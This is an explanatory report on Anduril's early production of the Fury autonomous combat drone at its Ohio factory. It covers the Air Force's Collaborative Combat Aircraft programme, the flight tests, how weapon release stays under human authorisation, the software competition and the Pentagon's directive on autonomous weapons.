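# Anduril's early start on producing the Fury autonomous combat drone, and the US-China race behind it

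## The New York Times report and its background

Fury is an uncrewed jet fighter that Anduril, a defence company in California, builds for the US Air Force. In March 2026 Anduril began producing it at Arsenal-1, its new factory in Pickaway County, Ohio, about three months ahead of the July date it had announced. Three weeks later, *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times report by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano, linked the early start to an American effort to catch up with China in combat drones.

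### What the Times reported

The article came out on 12 April 2026 under the full headline "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race", according to CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), a notice from the Georgetown University research centre where one of the article's interviewees works. Most of the article covers other subjects, including Ukraine's improvised drones and the Pentagon's targeting system Maven. One paragraph near the top discusses Anduril's new aircraft. In the article's account, China paraded drones in Beijing in September 2025, which alarmed Washington. Officials then put pressure on American companies, and Anduril started building.

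The reporters described much of that chain of events without citing a source. They stated as fact that the parade caused alarm in the United States, that US officials pushed domestic defence companies to do more, and that Anduril had begun manufacturing "A.I.-backed, self-flying drones" that "appeared similar" to the ones in Beijing. "Appeared" may refer to looks or may simply be a hedge. The reporters did not compare the drones' range, weapons or software.

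An unnamed defence official told The New York Times that production outside Columbus had started three months ahead of schedule as part of an effort to close the gap with China. Others spoke about the timing on the record. Jason Levin, a senior vice-president at Anduril, said in a March interview for Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) that production would start within days, ahead of the announced date of July. On 23 March the company confirmed that it had begun, as Anduril's hosts on a factory tour had led the reporter of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) to expect. The New York Times article gives only the official's word for the motive. It does not say what part, if any, the official had in the programme, and the Pentagon did not answer the reporters' request for comment.

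Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026), which covered the start as it happened, instead places it in the context of a surge of American military interest in uncrewed aircraft after their battlefield successes in Ukraine and Iran. This explanation is different from competition with China but compatible with it.

Three US defence and intelligence officials, who lacked permission to speak publicly about military capabilities, told the Times that Pentagon officials had concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat drones lagged China's. They also thought Russia was ahead in building factories that could produce advanced drones. The Times reported these assessments second-hand and gave no figures. It wrote that it was unclear which country was furthest ahead overall, since many programmes are still in research and governments keep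 the budgets secret, but it stated without qualification that China can manufacture autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match.

The article names Fury only in a photo caption, under a picture of a white aircraft on a factory floor. It does not use the names "Arsenal-1" or "Collaborative Combat Aircraft", the Air Force programme that Fury belongs to. The identification of the aircraft is fairly safe because the caption places Fury at Anduril's new factory outside Columbus and describes its production as recent. The three officials who spoke of the American programme for uncrewed combat drones probably meant Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but this is less certain because the reporters did not name it.

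Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told the Times in February that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent, and he argued that such weapons could prevent wars between great powers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, did not accept the arms-race description. He compared AI to electricity, a general technology that nobody would describe as the object of an arms race.

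### Anduril

The reporters began their account in September 2025. The company, the aircraft and the programme are all older than that.

Luckey co-founded Anduril in 2017, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026), and the company is based in Costa Mesa. Its early work for the federal government included AI-enabled sensor towers on the southern US border. It now makes drones, missile engines, radar systems and an undersea sensor that can survey the sea floor for commercial customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). In late 2024 a magazine reporter visited one of the company's weapons test sites. The resulting article, *We saw a demo of the new AI system* (2024), describes how Anduril was opening its software to outside parties so that they could share data and make battlefield decisions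 faster. Lattice, the company's main software platform, is also used in Fury.

Anduril is still small relative to its reputation. Its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, about double the year before, according to a post by its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, that Asianet Newsable summarised. Investors valued the company at $30.5 billion in mid-2025 and $61 billion in May 2026. By October, a sale of employees' shares valued it at $90 billion, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). That valuation is around forty times the 2025 revenue and makes sense only if investors expect Anduril to produce far more than it has so far. Opening a factory early is therefore good news for the company, whatever China does.

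In 2023 Anduril bought Blue Force Technologies, which had already developed a large drone called Fury. Anduril says it went from a clean-sheet design to a first flight in 556 days, a figure that The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026) repeats. The flight was on 31 October 2025, and 556 days earlier was 23 April 2024, the day before the Air Force announced that it would pay Anduril for prototypes. The count therefore seems to start with the contract, and "clean sheet" is a little inconsistent with buying an existing drone.

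### Why the Air Force wants uncrewed fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, is the Air Force's programme to buy jet-powered drones that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. One reason for the programme is the state of the crewed fleet. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said that according to extensive analysis the existing fighters would not succeed in plausible conflicts with China over Taiwan. Some of that analysis came from the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviews the institute's findings. By 2022 the Air Force fleet was less than half its 1990 size. About 80 percent of the fighters had outlasted their designed service lives, and their average age was roughly 30.

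Buying more conventional fighters is difficult because each generation costs much more than the last. CSIS estimated that unit costs have historically risen more than tenfold every 20 years. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that the next crewed fighter would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars apiece. An F-35, the newest American fighter in large-scale production, also takes two to three years to arrive after the military has ordered and paid for it, so an air force that lost many aircraft in the first months of a war could not expect to replace them during the war.

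Without a pilot, the aircraft can be simpler because designers can leave out the life support, displays and escape system, and design for a narrower set of jobs than the F-35 has to do. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter, Jennifer DiMascio wrote in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Officials also think much of the training could happen in simulation, she reported, so the drones would fly fewer hours than crewed jets and need less maintenance. These are the buyer's own hopes, which peacetime flying has yet to confirm.

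The Air Force wants what it calls "affordable mass", meaning more aircraft in the fight for the same money. In 2023 an Air Force official gave a notional figure of 1,000 CCAs, assuming that two would accompany each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. The drones could carry missiles, sensors or radar-jamming equipment, and help overwhelm air defences or confuse enemy pilots. The Air Force has said they would add to its crewed fighters, not replace them.

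China was therefore part of the reasoning well before the Beijing parade, but in a different role than in the Times article. Planners worried about Chinese missiles and air defences, and about having too few American aircraft to get past them. These concerns did not depend on China having combat drones.

CSIS counted six earlier Pentagon research projects that laid the technical groundwork for the programme over about a decade, including Skyborg, an Air Force laboratory project, and Air Combat Evolution, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The CSIS analysts expected CCA to spend more in its first two years than all six had spent in ten. The Air Force's 2025 budget request included $8.9 billion for CCA over five years.

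In early 2024 the Air Force gave initial design contracts to five companies: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. That April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build what it calls production-representative test articles, prototypes close enough to the final product for test results to apply to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* stressed that the other three could still compete for the production contract, but they would have had to pay for their own development in the meantime. General Atomics was an established maker of military drones. Anduril was the surprise, a venture-backed company that had beaten three of the largest American defence contractors to a fighter programme. CSIS welcomed the choice for that reason, since the Pentagon had complained for decades about how few suppliers it had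 left.

### What the letters mean

In March 2025 the Air Force designated Anduril's Fury prototype the YFQ-44A and its rival from General Atomics the YFQ-42A. The Air Force explained the code in *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*. Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed aircraft. The number identifies the design, and the final A marks its first version. The Air Force had never before given an uncrewed aircraft a fighter designation. General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, acknowledged that this might be "just symbolic".

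An aircraft loses the Y in its designation when it enters production. The Air Force counted that from June 2026, when it awarded production contracts to both companies and the drones became the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Official texts often shorten the second name to FQ-44. In July, John Malone, who runs Fury production, still used the old name, telling a crowd at the factory that his team had built "the first YFQ-44A", according to Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026).

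### Main events, April 2024 to October 2026

- 24 April 2024: The U.S. Air Force picks Anduril and General Atomics to build CCA prototypes.
- 16 January 2025: Anduril announces Arsenal-1 and plans to start production there in July 2026, as reported in the Associated Press' *Palmer Luckey's defense company, which thrived during Trump's first term* (2025).
- 3 March 2025: The Air Force announces the designations YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.
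- April 2025: Ground testing of Fury begins, according to Anduril's own timeline in the UK Defence Journal.
- 27 August 2025: The General Atomics prototype makes its first flight.
- September 2025: China shows drones designed to fly beside fighter jets at a parade in Beijing.
- 31 October 2025: Fury makes its first flight, as Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*.
- February 2026: Anduril starts armed flight testing of Fury.
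- 23 March 2026: Anduril says that Fury production has begun at Arsenal-1.
- 12 April 2026: The Times publishes its article.
- 20 April 2026: Air Combat Command reports that its Experimental Operations Unit has finished an exercise with CCAs at Edwards Air Force Base in California.
- 17 June 2026: Anduril and General Atomics win production contracts, which the service sets out in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.
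- 27 July 2026: The first Fury built in Ohio leaves the line, according to JobsOhio's *First Ohio-Built Fury Rolls Off Anduril's Arsenal-1 Production Line* (2026).
- 14 September 2026: Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reports flights in the company of crewed fighters.
- 16 October 2026: Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reports that the pilot of an F-22 fighter has directed a Fury in flight for the first time.

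## Fury and the other Anduril products planned for the factory

Fury was the only Anduril product that went into production early. In March, the company was still planning to make three others at Arsenal-1 by the end of 2026: the Roadrunner interceptor, the Barracuda family of cruise missiles and a classified system. In January 2026, Anduril had named Fury as the factory's first product, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026).

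### The three other products

Roadrunner is a jet-powered drone that takes off vertically to intercept an incoming drone or missile. If the operator decides not to attack, it can fly back and land, unlike an ordinary interceptor missile. Barracuda is a jet-powered cruise missile that Anduril promotes mainly for its low price. Neither is part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

Less is public about the classified system. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes it as a "platform" and places it in a separate part of Building 1, the first of seven planned buildings. Defence companies usually reserve the word "platform" for vehicles and aircraft, so the system is probably not another missile. The reporter for Air & Space Forces Magazine, who toured the factory the same week, noticed construction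 behind a wall for "a separate weapons program", which may be the same system.

The two accounts differ slightly on what Anduril promised by the end of the year. In one, the factory would be producing all three systems. In the other, Roadrunner and Barracuda would have production lines, but Anduril would only be "standing up" production of the classified platform, which could mean it was still far from finishing any units.

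By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of these lines had opened. The Pentagon wants more Barracudas. In July it signed a framework agreement with Anduril to expand production of "affordable stand-off munitions", weapons that an aircraft or launcher can fire from a safe distance, according to *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (Singsit, 2026). But the agreement does not establish that anyone is building the missile in Ohio. The factory's workforce had passed 300 by 19 October, according to *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (J News Network, 2026), ahead of the company's March forecast of 250 by the end of the year. Some of those people may be preparing new lines, or they may all be building Furys. A classified line could also have opened without an announcement.

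*Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026) reported that JobsOhio, the state's private economic development corporation, gave Anduril a $310 million grant in 2025. The company has forecast 4,000 jobs at the site over a decade. About 30 people started the Fury line, and even with extra shifts, Fury alone seems unlikely to need thousands of workers.

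### What kind of aircraft Fury is

Fury is a single-engine jet that the Air Force plans to use first for air-to-air combat. It carries radar-guided missiles and fires them at enemy aircraft when a human operator gives the order.

Defense Daily classed Fury as a Group 5 drone, the Pentagon's top category, which starts at a maximum take-off weight of 1,320 pounds and an operating altitude of 18,000 feet. This broad category also includes the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with a wider wingspan than most Boeing 737s. Fury is one of the smaller drones in the category, and is much smaller than the F-35s it has flown beside.

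Fury's design speed is Mach 0.95, just under the speed of sound, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies*. In September 2023 Palmer Luckey wrote that Fury could pull 9 g at that speed, which means turning hard enough to load its structure with nine times its own weight. Crewed fighters such as the F-16 have about the same limit. But no Fury had flown when Luckey wrote this, so the figures were design targets that nobody had yet measured.

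Photographs that Anduril released in September 2026 show a Fury carrying two 500-pound guided bombs and two rocket pods on external racks, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*. Carrying weapons outside keeps the aircraft simple but increases drag and strengthens its radar reflection. This is somewhat at odds with the stealth features in the original design, which Parsch (2025), in *Anduril FQ-44 Fury*, lists alongside its single turbofan engine and interchangeable payloads.

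Fury is most distinctive for its manufacturing choices. Anduril told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft has about 5,000 "line item" parts, meaning entries in the parts list, each of which can cover many identical bolts. The company also said that 94 percent of the components are commercially available, and the engine comes from the business-jet market. If both figures refer to the same list, roughly 300 entries are for parts that Anduril cannot buy off the shelf. These could easily include the hardest parts to make, and the 94 percent figure doesn't show how much of the aircraft's cost comes from commercial parts.

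Anduril chose aluminium for the Fury's airframe over titanium, which is stronger for its weight but much harder to machine. Its officials told Breaking Defense that they also avoid castings and forgings. These parts come from specialised foundries and presses, and waiting for them can delay a factory's efforts to raise output quickly. Using ordinary metalworking and existing suppliers reduces these bottlenecks, though Anduril must still compete with business-jet makers for engines.

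### Blue Force Technologies and the "clean sheet"

Blue Force Technologies, a small company with factories in North Carolina, originally designed Fury to play the enemy in training. The American military pays private companies to fly against its pilots, but most of those companies used old fighters or business jets, which were expensive to run and could not imitate current threats, according to TWZ's *The Rise Of Fury*. Blue Force saw an opportunity to offer a drone instead. Its first concept, Grackle, became REDmedium and then Fury. In 2019 and 2020, the company paid for the early work with its own money and small contracts from AFWERX, an Air Force office that funds new technology.

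Fury, which the Times presented as an answer to China's drones, was originally supposed to imitate stealthy fifth-generation fighters, such as China's J-20, in training. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave Blue Force a contract to develop it in early 2022, Parsch writes. In 2023 the Air Force cancelled the training requirement and dropped Fury, and Anduril bought Blue Force that September.

Fury's design was well advanced when Anduril bought Blue Force. Aviation Week reported that the drone had passed its critical design review, which normally comes before a company starts building hardware, and that Blue Force had tested the propulsion system in a wind tunnel. Anduril (2023) dated the work on Fury to 2019 in its announcement of the deal. Chris Brose, the company's chief strategy officer, called Fury "a mature aircraft" and said that Blue Force was "very far along", according to Washington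 Technology's *Anduril buys drone maker amid Pentagon push for autonomous aircraft* (2023).

These statements are hard to reconcile with the later claim of 556 days from a clean sheet to a first flight. Anduril has also given the same number with other starting points. Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, reported that Jason Levin counted from when "development began". In an Anduril text that MilitaryLeak (2026) carried, the count starts when the Air Force chose the company in April 2024. Only this last version fits the known history, because development had begun about five years earlier.

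Anduril has some grounds for calling Fury a "clean sheet" design. No physical Fury had flown before Anduril bought Blue Force. A digital model had "flown" aboard the X-62, a test jet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril Purchases Autonomous Aircraft Developer Blue Force Technologies*. Fury's role also changed from imitating an enemy in training to carrying real missiles, which could have required substantial redesign. The airframe material may also suggest a redesign, since Blue Force specialised in composites and Anduril now talks about aluminium. But Anduril would have to show how much of the old design it discarded for "clean sheet" to be a fair description.

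Anduril took an advanced but unflown design and flew it about 18 months after winning the contract, a little over two years after buying Blue Force, and about six years after Blue Force started work on it. That is still quick for a jet fighter. The early start in Ohio is also less surprising given that engineers had been working on Fury for around seven years by March 2026.

### Flight tests from October 2025 to December 2026

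Anduril officials expect production aircraft to differ little from the prototypes, so the test results should mostly apply to the Furys built in Ohio. But nearly everything public about the tests comes from the Air Force and the companies, and they have released few numbers.

Fury first flew at the end of October 2025, and Losey reported that Anduril was keen to emphasise that the flight was semi-autonomous. A spokesperson told Cushman that the programme had moved quickly partly because the vehicle was simple and partly because Anduril worked closely with the Air Force, which had access to the company's design files. By late February 2026 several Furys were flying regularly, and engineers had begun testing mission software from another company, Shield AI, on them.

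In the "armed" flights of February, Fury carried an inert AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, Breaking Defense reported. The missile stays attached to the aircraft throughout a captive-carry test of this kind. Engineers use the test to check whether the structure can bear the load, how the aircraft handles with a missile on it, and whether the two are compatible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*. Programme officials described the phase as developmental, with no bearing yet on operational use.

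In April the focus shifted from the aircraft to its future operators. The Air Force had formally set up its Experimental Operations Unit in June 2025 to work out how to use CCAs while engineers were still testing them. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the unit flew a series of sorties with Fury and practised deploying and sustaining the drone away from its home base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). One airman did pre-flight checks on an inert munition. Anduril technicians shared the maintenance work, so the exercise did not test whether the Air Force could keep the drones flying on its own. Edwards is also the service's main flight-test base, and its test wing provided dedicated infrastructure that a remote Pacific airstrip would lack.

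Fury fired its first missile in mid-July, over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes Fury firing an AIM-120 at a "digital target", an enemy aircraft that existed only as data. Testers had first flown with inert missiles, then checked in simulation that the aircraft and the missile exchanged data properly and followed an operator's commands. Stassis adds that the missile was inert and the target was beyond line of sight.

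"Live fire" describes the launch accurately, but the rest of the test less so. The missile left the aircraft safely, and launch is one of the riskier moments in any weapons programme. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the test let his teams check their computer models against real data. But there was no physical target, so the test could not show whether Fury, or the aircraft and radars supplying it with information, could find and follow a real opponent that was manoeuvring and jamming.

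Later that month the Air Force announced that the Experimental Operations Unit had finished an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Fury flew several sorties alongside crewed fighters to support a doctrine of spreading aircraft across many small bases, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*. The combat scenarios were simulated. The Air Force said the exercise had demonstrated "reliability and extended range" but gave no figures for either.

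The Air Force did not say which fighters took part in the July exercise. At a conference in September, Anduril said they included F-35s and that Fury had flown in formation with them during the exercise. D'Urso notes that the F-35 pilots did not control the drone. The flight tested whether crewed and uncrewed jets could safely share airspace, and Newdick reported that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of the two operating as a team.

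At the same conference, Anduril publicised fit checks with air-to-ground weapons. Besides the bombs and rocket pods, photographs show Small Diameter Bombs, and the company listed air-launched cruise missiles and targeting pods as compatible. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, suggested that the production aircraft could have a broader strike role. But a fit check is an early step, in which technicians mount the weapon on a parked aircraft to see whether it fits, and Anduril itself called the configurations "notional". About five months passed between the announcement of the AIM-120 captive-carry flights and the first launch, and each new type of bomb would need its own tests.

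In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled one Fury from the cockpit, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The pilot sent "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out, flying manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force announced the flight on 16 October. The F-22 went first because the Air Force has made it the "threshold platform", the fighter that CCAs must be able to work with before any other.

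This was the most important test of the programme's basic idea, because a drone wingman that takes orders only from the ground is of limited use to the pilot beside it. Technically, it was a small step. General Atomics had already paired an older drone, the MQ-20, with an F-22 in November 2025, according to AIN, so the new part was using a CCA. The pilot also managed only one drone, while the Air Force's notional 2023 plan assumed two for each fighter. The added workload of a second drone in combat has yet to be tested.

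Next, on 26 October, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew multiple CCAs in formation, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the drones also practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that CCAs would join Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise.

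By December, General Atomics' rival YFQ-42A, one of which has crashed during the programme, had also fired a missile. It launched an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. An internal bay hides the missile from enemy radar until launch, an advantage Fury lacks because it carries its weapons externally.

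## How autonomous Fury is

Fury flies itself, but a person decides whether it shoots. The New York Times called the new drones "A.I.-backed" and "self-flying", while the Air Force calls them semi-autonomous. The two descriptions are compatible because "semi-autonomous", in the Pentagon's formal vocabulary, refers to who chooses the target, not who flies the aircraft.

That vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human input. Neither definition covers steering, so a drone could cross an ocean and land with nobody at the controls and still count as semi-autonomous. The Air Force also uses "semi-autonomous" more loosely, as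 in "semi-autonomous flight", a phrase the directive does not define.

### Four kinds of control

Fury has no remote pilot, meaning nobody steers it from elsewhere over a radio link. "There is no stick and throttle," Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice-president, told reporters a few weeks before the first flight, according to *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025). General Atomics, by contrast, had people remotely pilot the first flight of its YFQ-42A, as it does with every new aircraft. A company spokesman said this gave better data and less risk.

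Anduril supplies Fury's flight autonomy, the software that taxis the aircraft, takes off, follows a route and lands. Salmon described an operator pressing a button and the aircraft taxiing to points people had already set, then coming back. The first flight also followed a preplanned profile, with people on the ground overseeing it. At that stage the software was closer to a very capable autopilot than to anything that makes tactical decisions. Autopilots can still fail badly. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, General Atomics said the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

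Mission autonomy is separate software that determines how to carry out a tactical task. If a pilot orders an intercept, it sets the heading, the altitude and when to turn. "A.I.-backed" fits this layer best, although "AI" covers a wide range of methods here. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, test teams have flown XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCAs. Their software agents ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, according to Aerospace America's report on a panel of officers and an Anduril engineer at a 2026 aviation conference.

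A person must authorise any weapon release. The panel said software can help identify threats and recommend an attack, while an operator confirms that the target is hostile and makes the decision to fire. Major Trent McMullen, who works on the Eglin tests, said his teams required the agents to request permission even before simulated shots.

The operator can be in another aircraft. An F-22 pilot directed a Fury in October, acting as an airborne "quarterback", as Stassis (2026) puts it in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Most headlines said the pilot "controlled" the drone, which is a little misleading because the pilot did not steer it.

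### An illustrative mission

The mission below is an illustration that combines things Fury or its stand-ins have done separately with things the Pentagon's rules allow. No Fury is publicly known to have flown it from start to finish. An F-22 pilot takes one Fury to stop a group of approaching enemy fighters.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take-off | Taxis and takes off on a preset route | Sets the plan and presses the button | Losey |
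| 2. Transit | Flies to a designated point | Whether to let the flight continue | Losey; Aerospace America |
| 3. Handover | Mission autonomy takes over the tactical flying | Which task the drone gets | Aerospace America; D'Urso |
| 4. Intercept | Chooses the manoeuvres that carry out the order | Whether to keep the order or change it | D'Urso; Aerospace America |
| 5. Identification | Tracks aircraft and recommends a target | Whether the target is hostile | Aerospace America |
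| 6. Release | Requests permission and, once it has it, may time the shot | Whether to attack this target | Aerospace America; Department of Defense |
| 7. After launch | The missile homes in on the target | Whether to order another attack | Department of Defense |
| 8. Return | Flies back and lands | When to call the drone home | Losey |

Human authority is most likely to weaken at steps 5 and 6. The target may be far beyond visual range, so the pilot judges it from a display, using information that software has largely gathered and sorted. A pilot who approves a recommendation within two seconds has exercised legal authority but may not have used much judgement.

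The Air Force hopes instead that one operator can manage several aircraft and concentrate on the decisions that need a human. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told the panel that CCAs respond to "intent-based" commands, which state a goal and let the aircraft work out how to achieve it. One operator could plausibly manage one or two drones this way, but with more drones, the pilot has less attention for each request for permission.

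The team at Eglin has begun to measure the problem. In its most recent scenario, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two autonomous XQ-58s in a simulated long-range fight, mainly so that the team could study pilots' workload and how well they understood the situation. The test led to recommendations on how a cockpit should display what the autonomous software is doing and what it will do next. McMullen also wants to be able to question the software after a mission, much as instructors question pilots in a debrief, but it is hard to work out why a neural network made a given manoeuvre.

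CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. For Fury, that would probably extend the scrutiny to the sensors and sorting software that feed the pilot's display, even if they are on another aircraft.

### Software sold separately

McMullen said the hardest part of the Eglin work was integrating the AI agents, not creating them. His team had to fit them to older hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind. The Air Force is trying to avoid a repeat with a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA.

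A-GRA, which the government owns, governs how mission autonomy and an aircraft fit together, so that any compliant software should run on any compliant drone. GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft arm of General Atomics, described one such combination, in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software worked through A-GRA with the YFQ-42A's flight control system. Roughly, the mission software issues a command and the aircraft's own system works out how to move the control surfaces, so the software company doesn't have to write a new flight control system for each airframe.

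This lets the Air Force buy the software separately from the aircraft, a policy it calls "software sold separately". The service can switch to a better package without redesigning the drone, and the aircraft's maker cannot lock it into one product. The Air Force requires every vendor to keep complying as the standard changes, even after passing once.

The two aircraft share a standard, but they carry their missiles differently and will handle differently, so software that performs well on one may need more work on the other. New versions also need new tests, because Directive 3000.09 requires checks that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. This requirement limits how quickly the Air Force can use the "easily updatable" software it advertises.

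### The February 2026 flight

The main public demonstration of A-GRA on Fury took place in February 2026. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind, the mission autonomy software of the defence company Shield AI, took over and ran a series of test cards (written lists of manoeuvres and conditions). Anduril then switched the aircraft in flight to its own software, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which ran the same cards before Fury returned to land. Jason Levin of Anduril gave this account in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026).

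The cards represented ways the Air Force might use the drones in future, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026). Shield AI said that Hivemind had completed every test point needed to show full integration. Shield AI placed the flight over the Mojave Desert in California, but Aerospace America placed it at Eglin, on the other side of the country. The Mojave seems more likely because Fury's other early test flights were in California.

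The flight is good evidence that A-GRA can connect different companies' software to an aircraft. Software from two companies ran on one airframe in a single sortie, without a landing to reload the computer. Hivemind's part of the flight is stronger evidence than Lattice's, because Anduril built the aircraft and could be expected to make Lattice run on it. Collins had flown its software on the General Atomics aircraft the same month, so the standard was already working on two airframes.

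The test is weak evidence of how well either package would fight. The companies published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell which did better or how demanding the test cards were. One aircraft flying set test points also shows little about how several drones would perform against an opponent who jams their radios and acts unpredictably. A harder test of A-GRA would be to run one package on both types of aircraft and compare the results.

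Anduril had a commercial reason to include Lattice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the Air Force was not considering it for Increment 1 at the time. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* says the service had paired Shield AI with Fury and Collins with the YFQ-42A. Four months later Lattice was in the competition. The flight may have helped, but the Air Force has not said so.

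### The software competition

On 17 June 2026, when it awarded the aircraft contracts, the Air Force also put Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI in a pool of mission autonomy vendors for six years. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money to speed up their work for Increment 1. All three had already flown their software on CCA prototypes, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones*.

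The three vendors are competing in two six-month phases. After the first, the Air Force will compare each software package with its criteria for initial operating capability, the minimum it needs for a first operational force, and keep one or two vendors for the second. It plans to choose a single primary provider by summer 2027, and that provider's software must have met the criteria by then, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

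If the first six months began with the June award, they end around 17 December 2026, so the result was not yet due in early December. Hivemind's flight with several CCAs in formation on 26 October fell within this phase and presumably helped Shield AI's case. The Air Force may have seen equally good results from the other two without publishing them.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that the service could order licences from any of the six companies even after choosing a winner. At the three-year point, it plans a large fly-off to decide whether to stay with the first winner.

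The U.S. Air Force says it will pay a software vendor the whole licence fee only if the vendor delivers a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback. Unlike an ordinary sale, this gives the vendor a reason to keep improving its software after winning a contract. How much this motivates the vendor depends on how much of the fee is at risk, and the Air Force gave no figure in its June announcement.

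Anduril is the only company with CCA contracts for both aircraft and software (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*). Its position is awkward because its engineers have to help rivals' software run well on Fury while competing with them. A-GRA should make favouritism harder, but Anduril still knows the aircraft better than anyone else. Anduril says Lattice now fully complies with A-GRA, so the company could also sell software for its competitor's drone.

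Anduril started building Furys in Ohio in March, more than a year before the Air Force expects to choose the software that will direct them in combat. Building the aircraft first is part of the plan, though it would be alarming with a conventional fighter. The plan depends on new software being as easy to install as the February flight suggested.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who rejected the arms-race description in the Times article, ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

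The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Borger told the conference panel that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, which is stricter than the text. The Pentagon may develop a weapon that selects its own targets if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals in urgent cases. A person authorises Fury's shots because the Air Force has chosen to build and use the drone that way, and because letting it fire without that authorisation would normally need extra approval.

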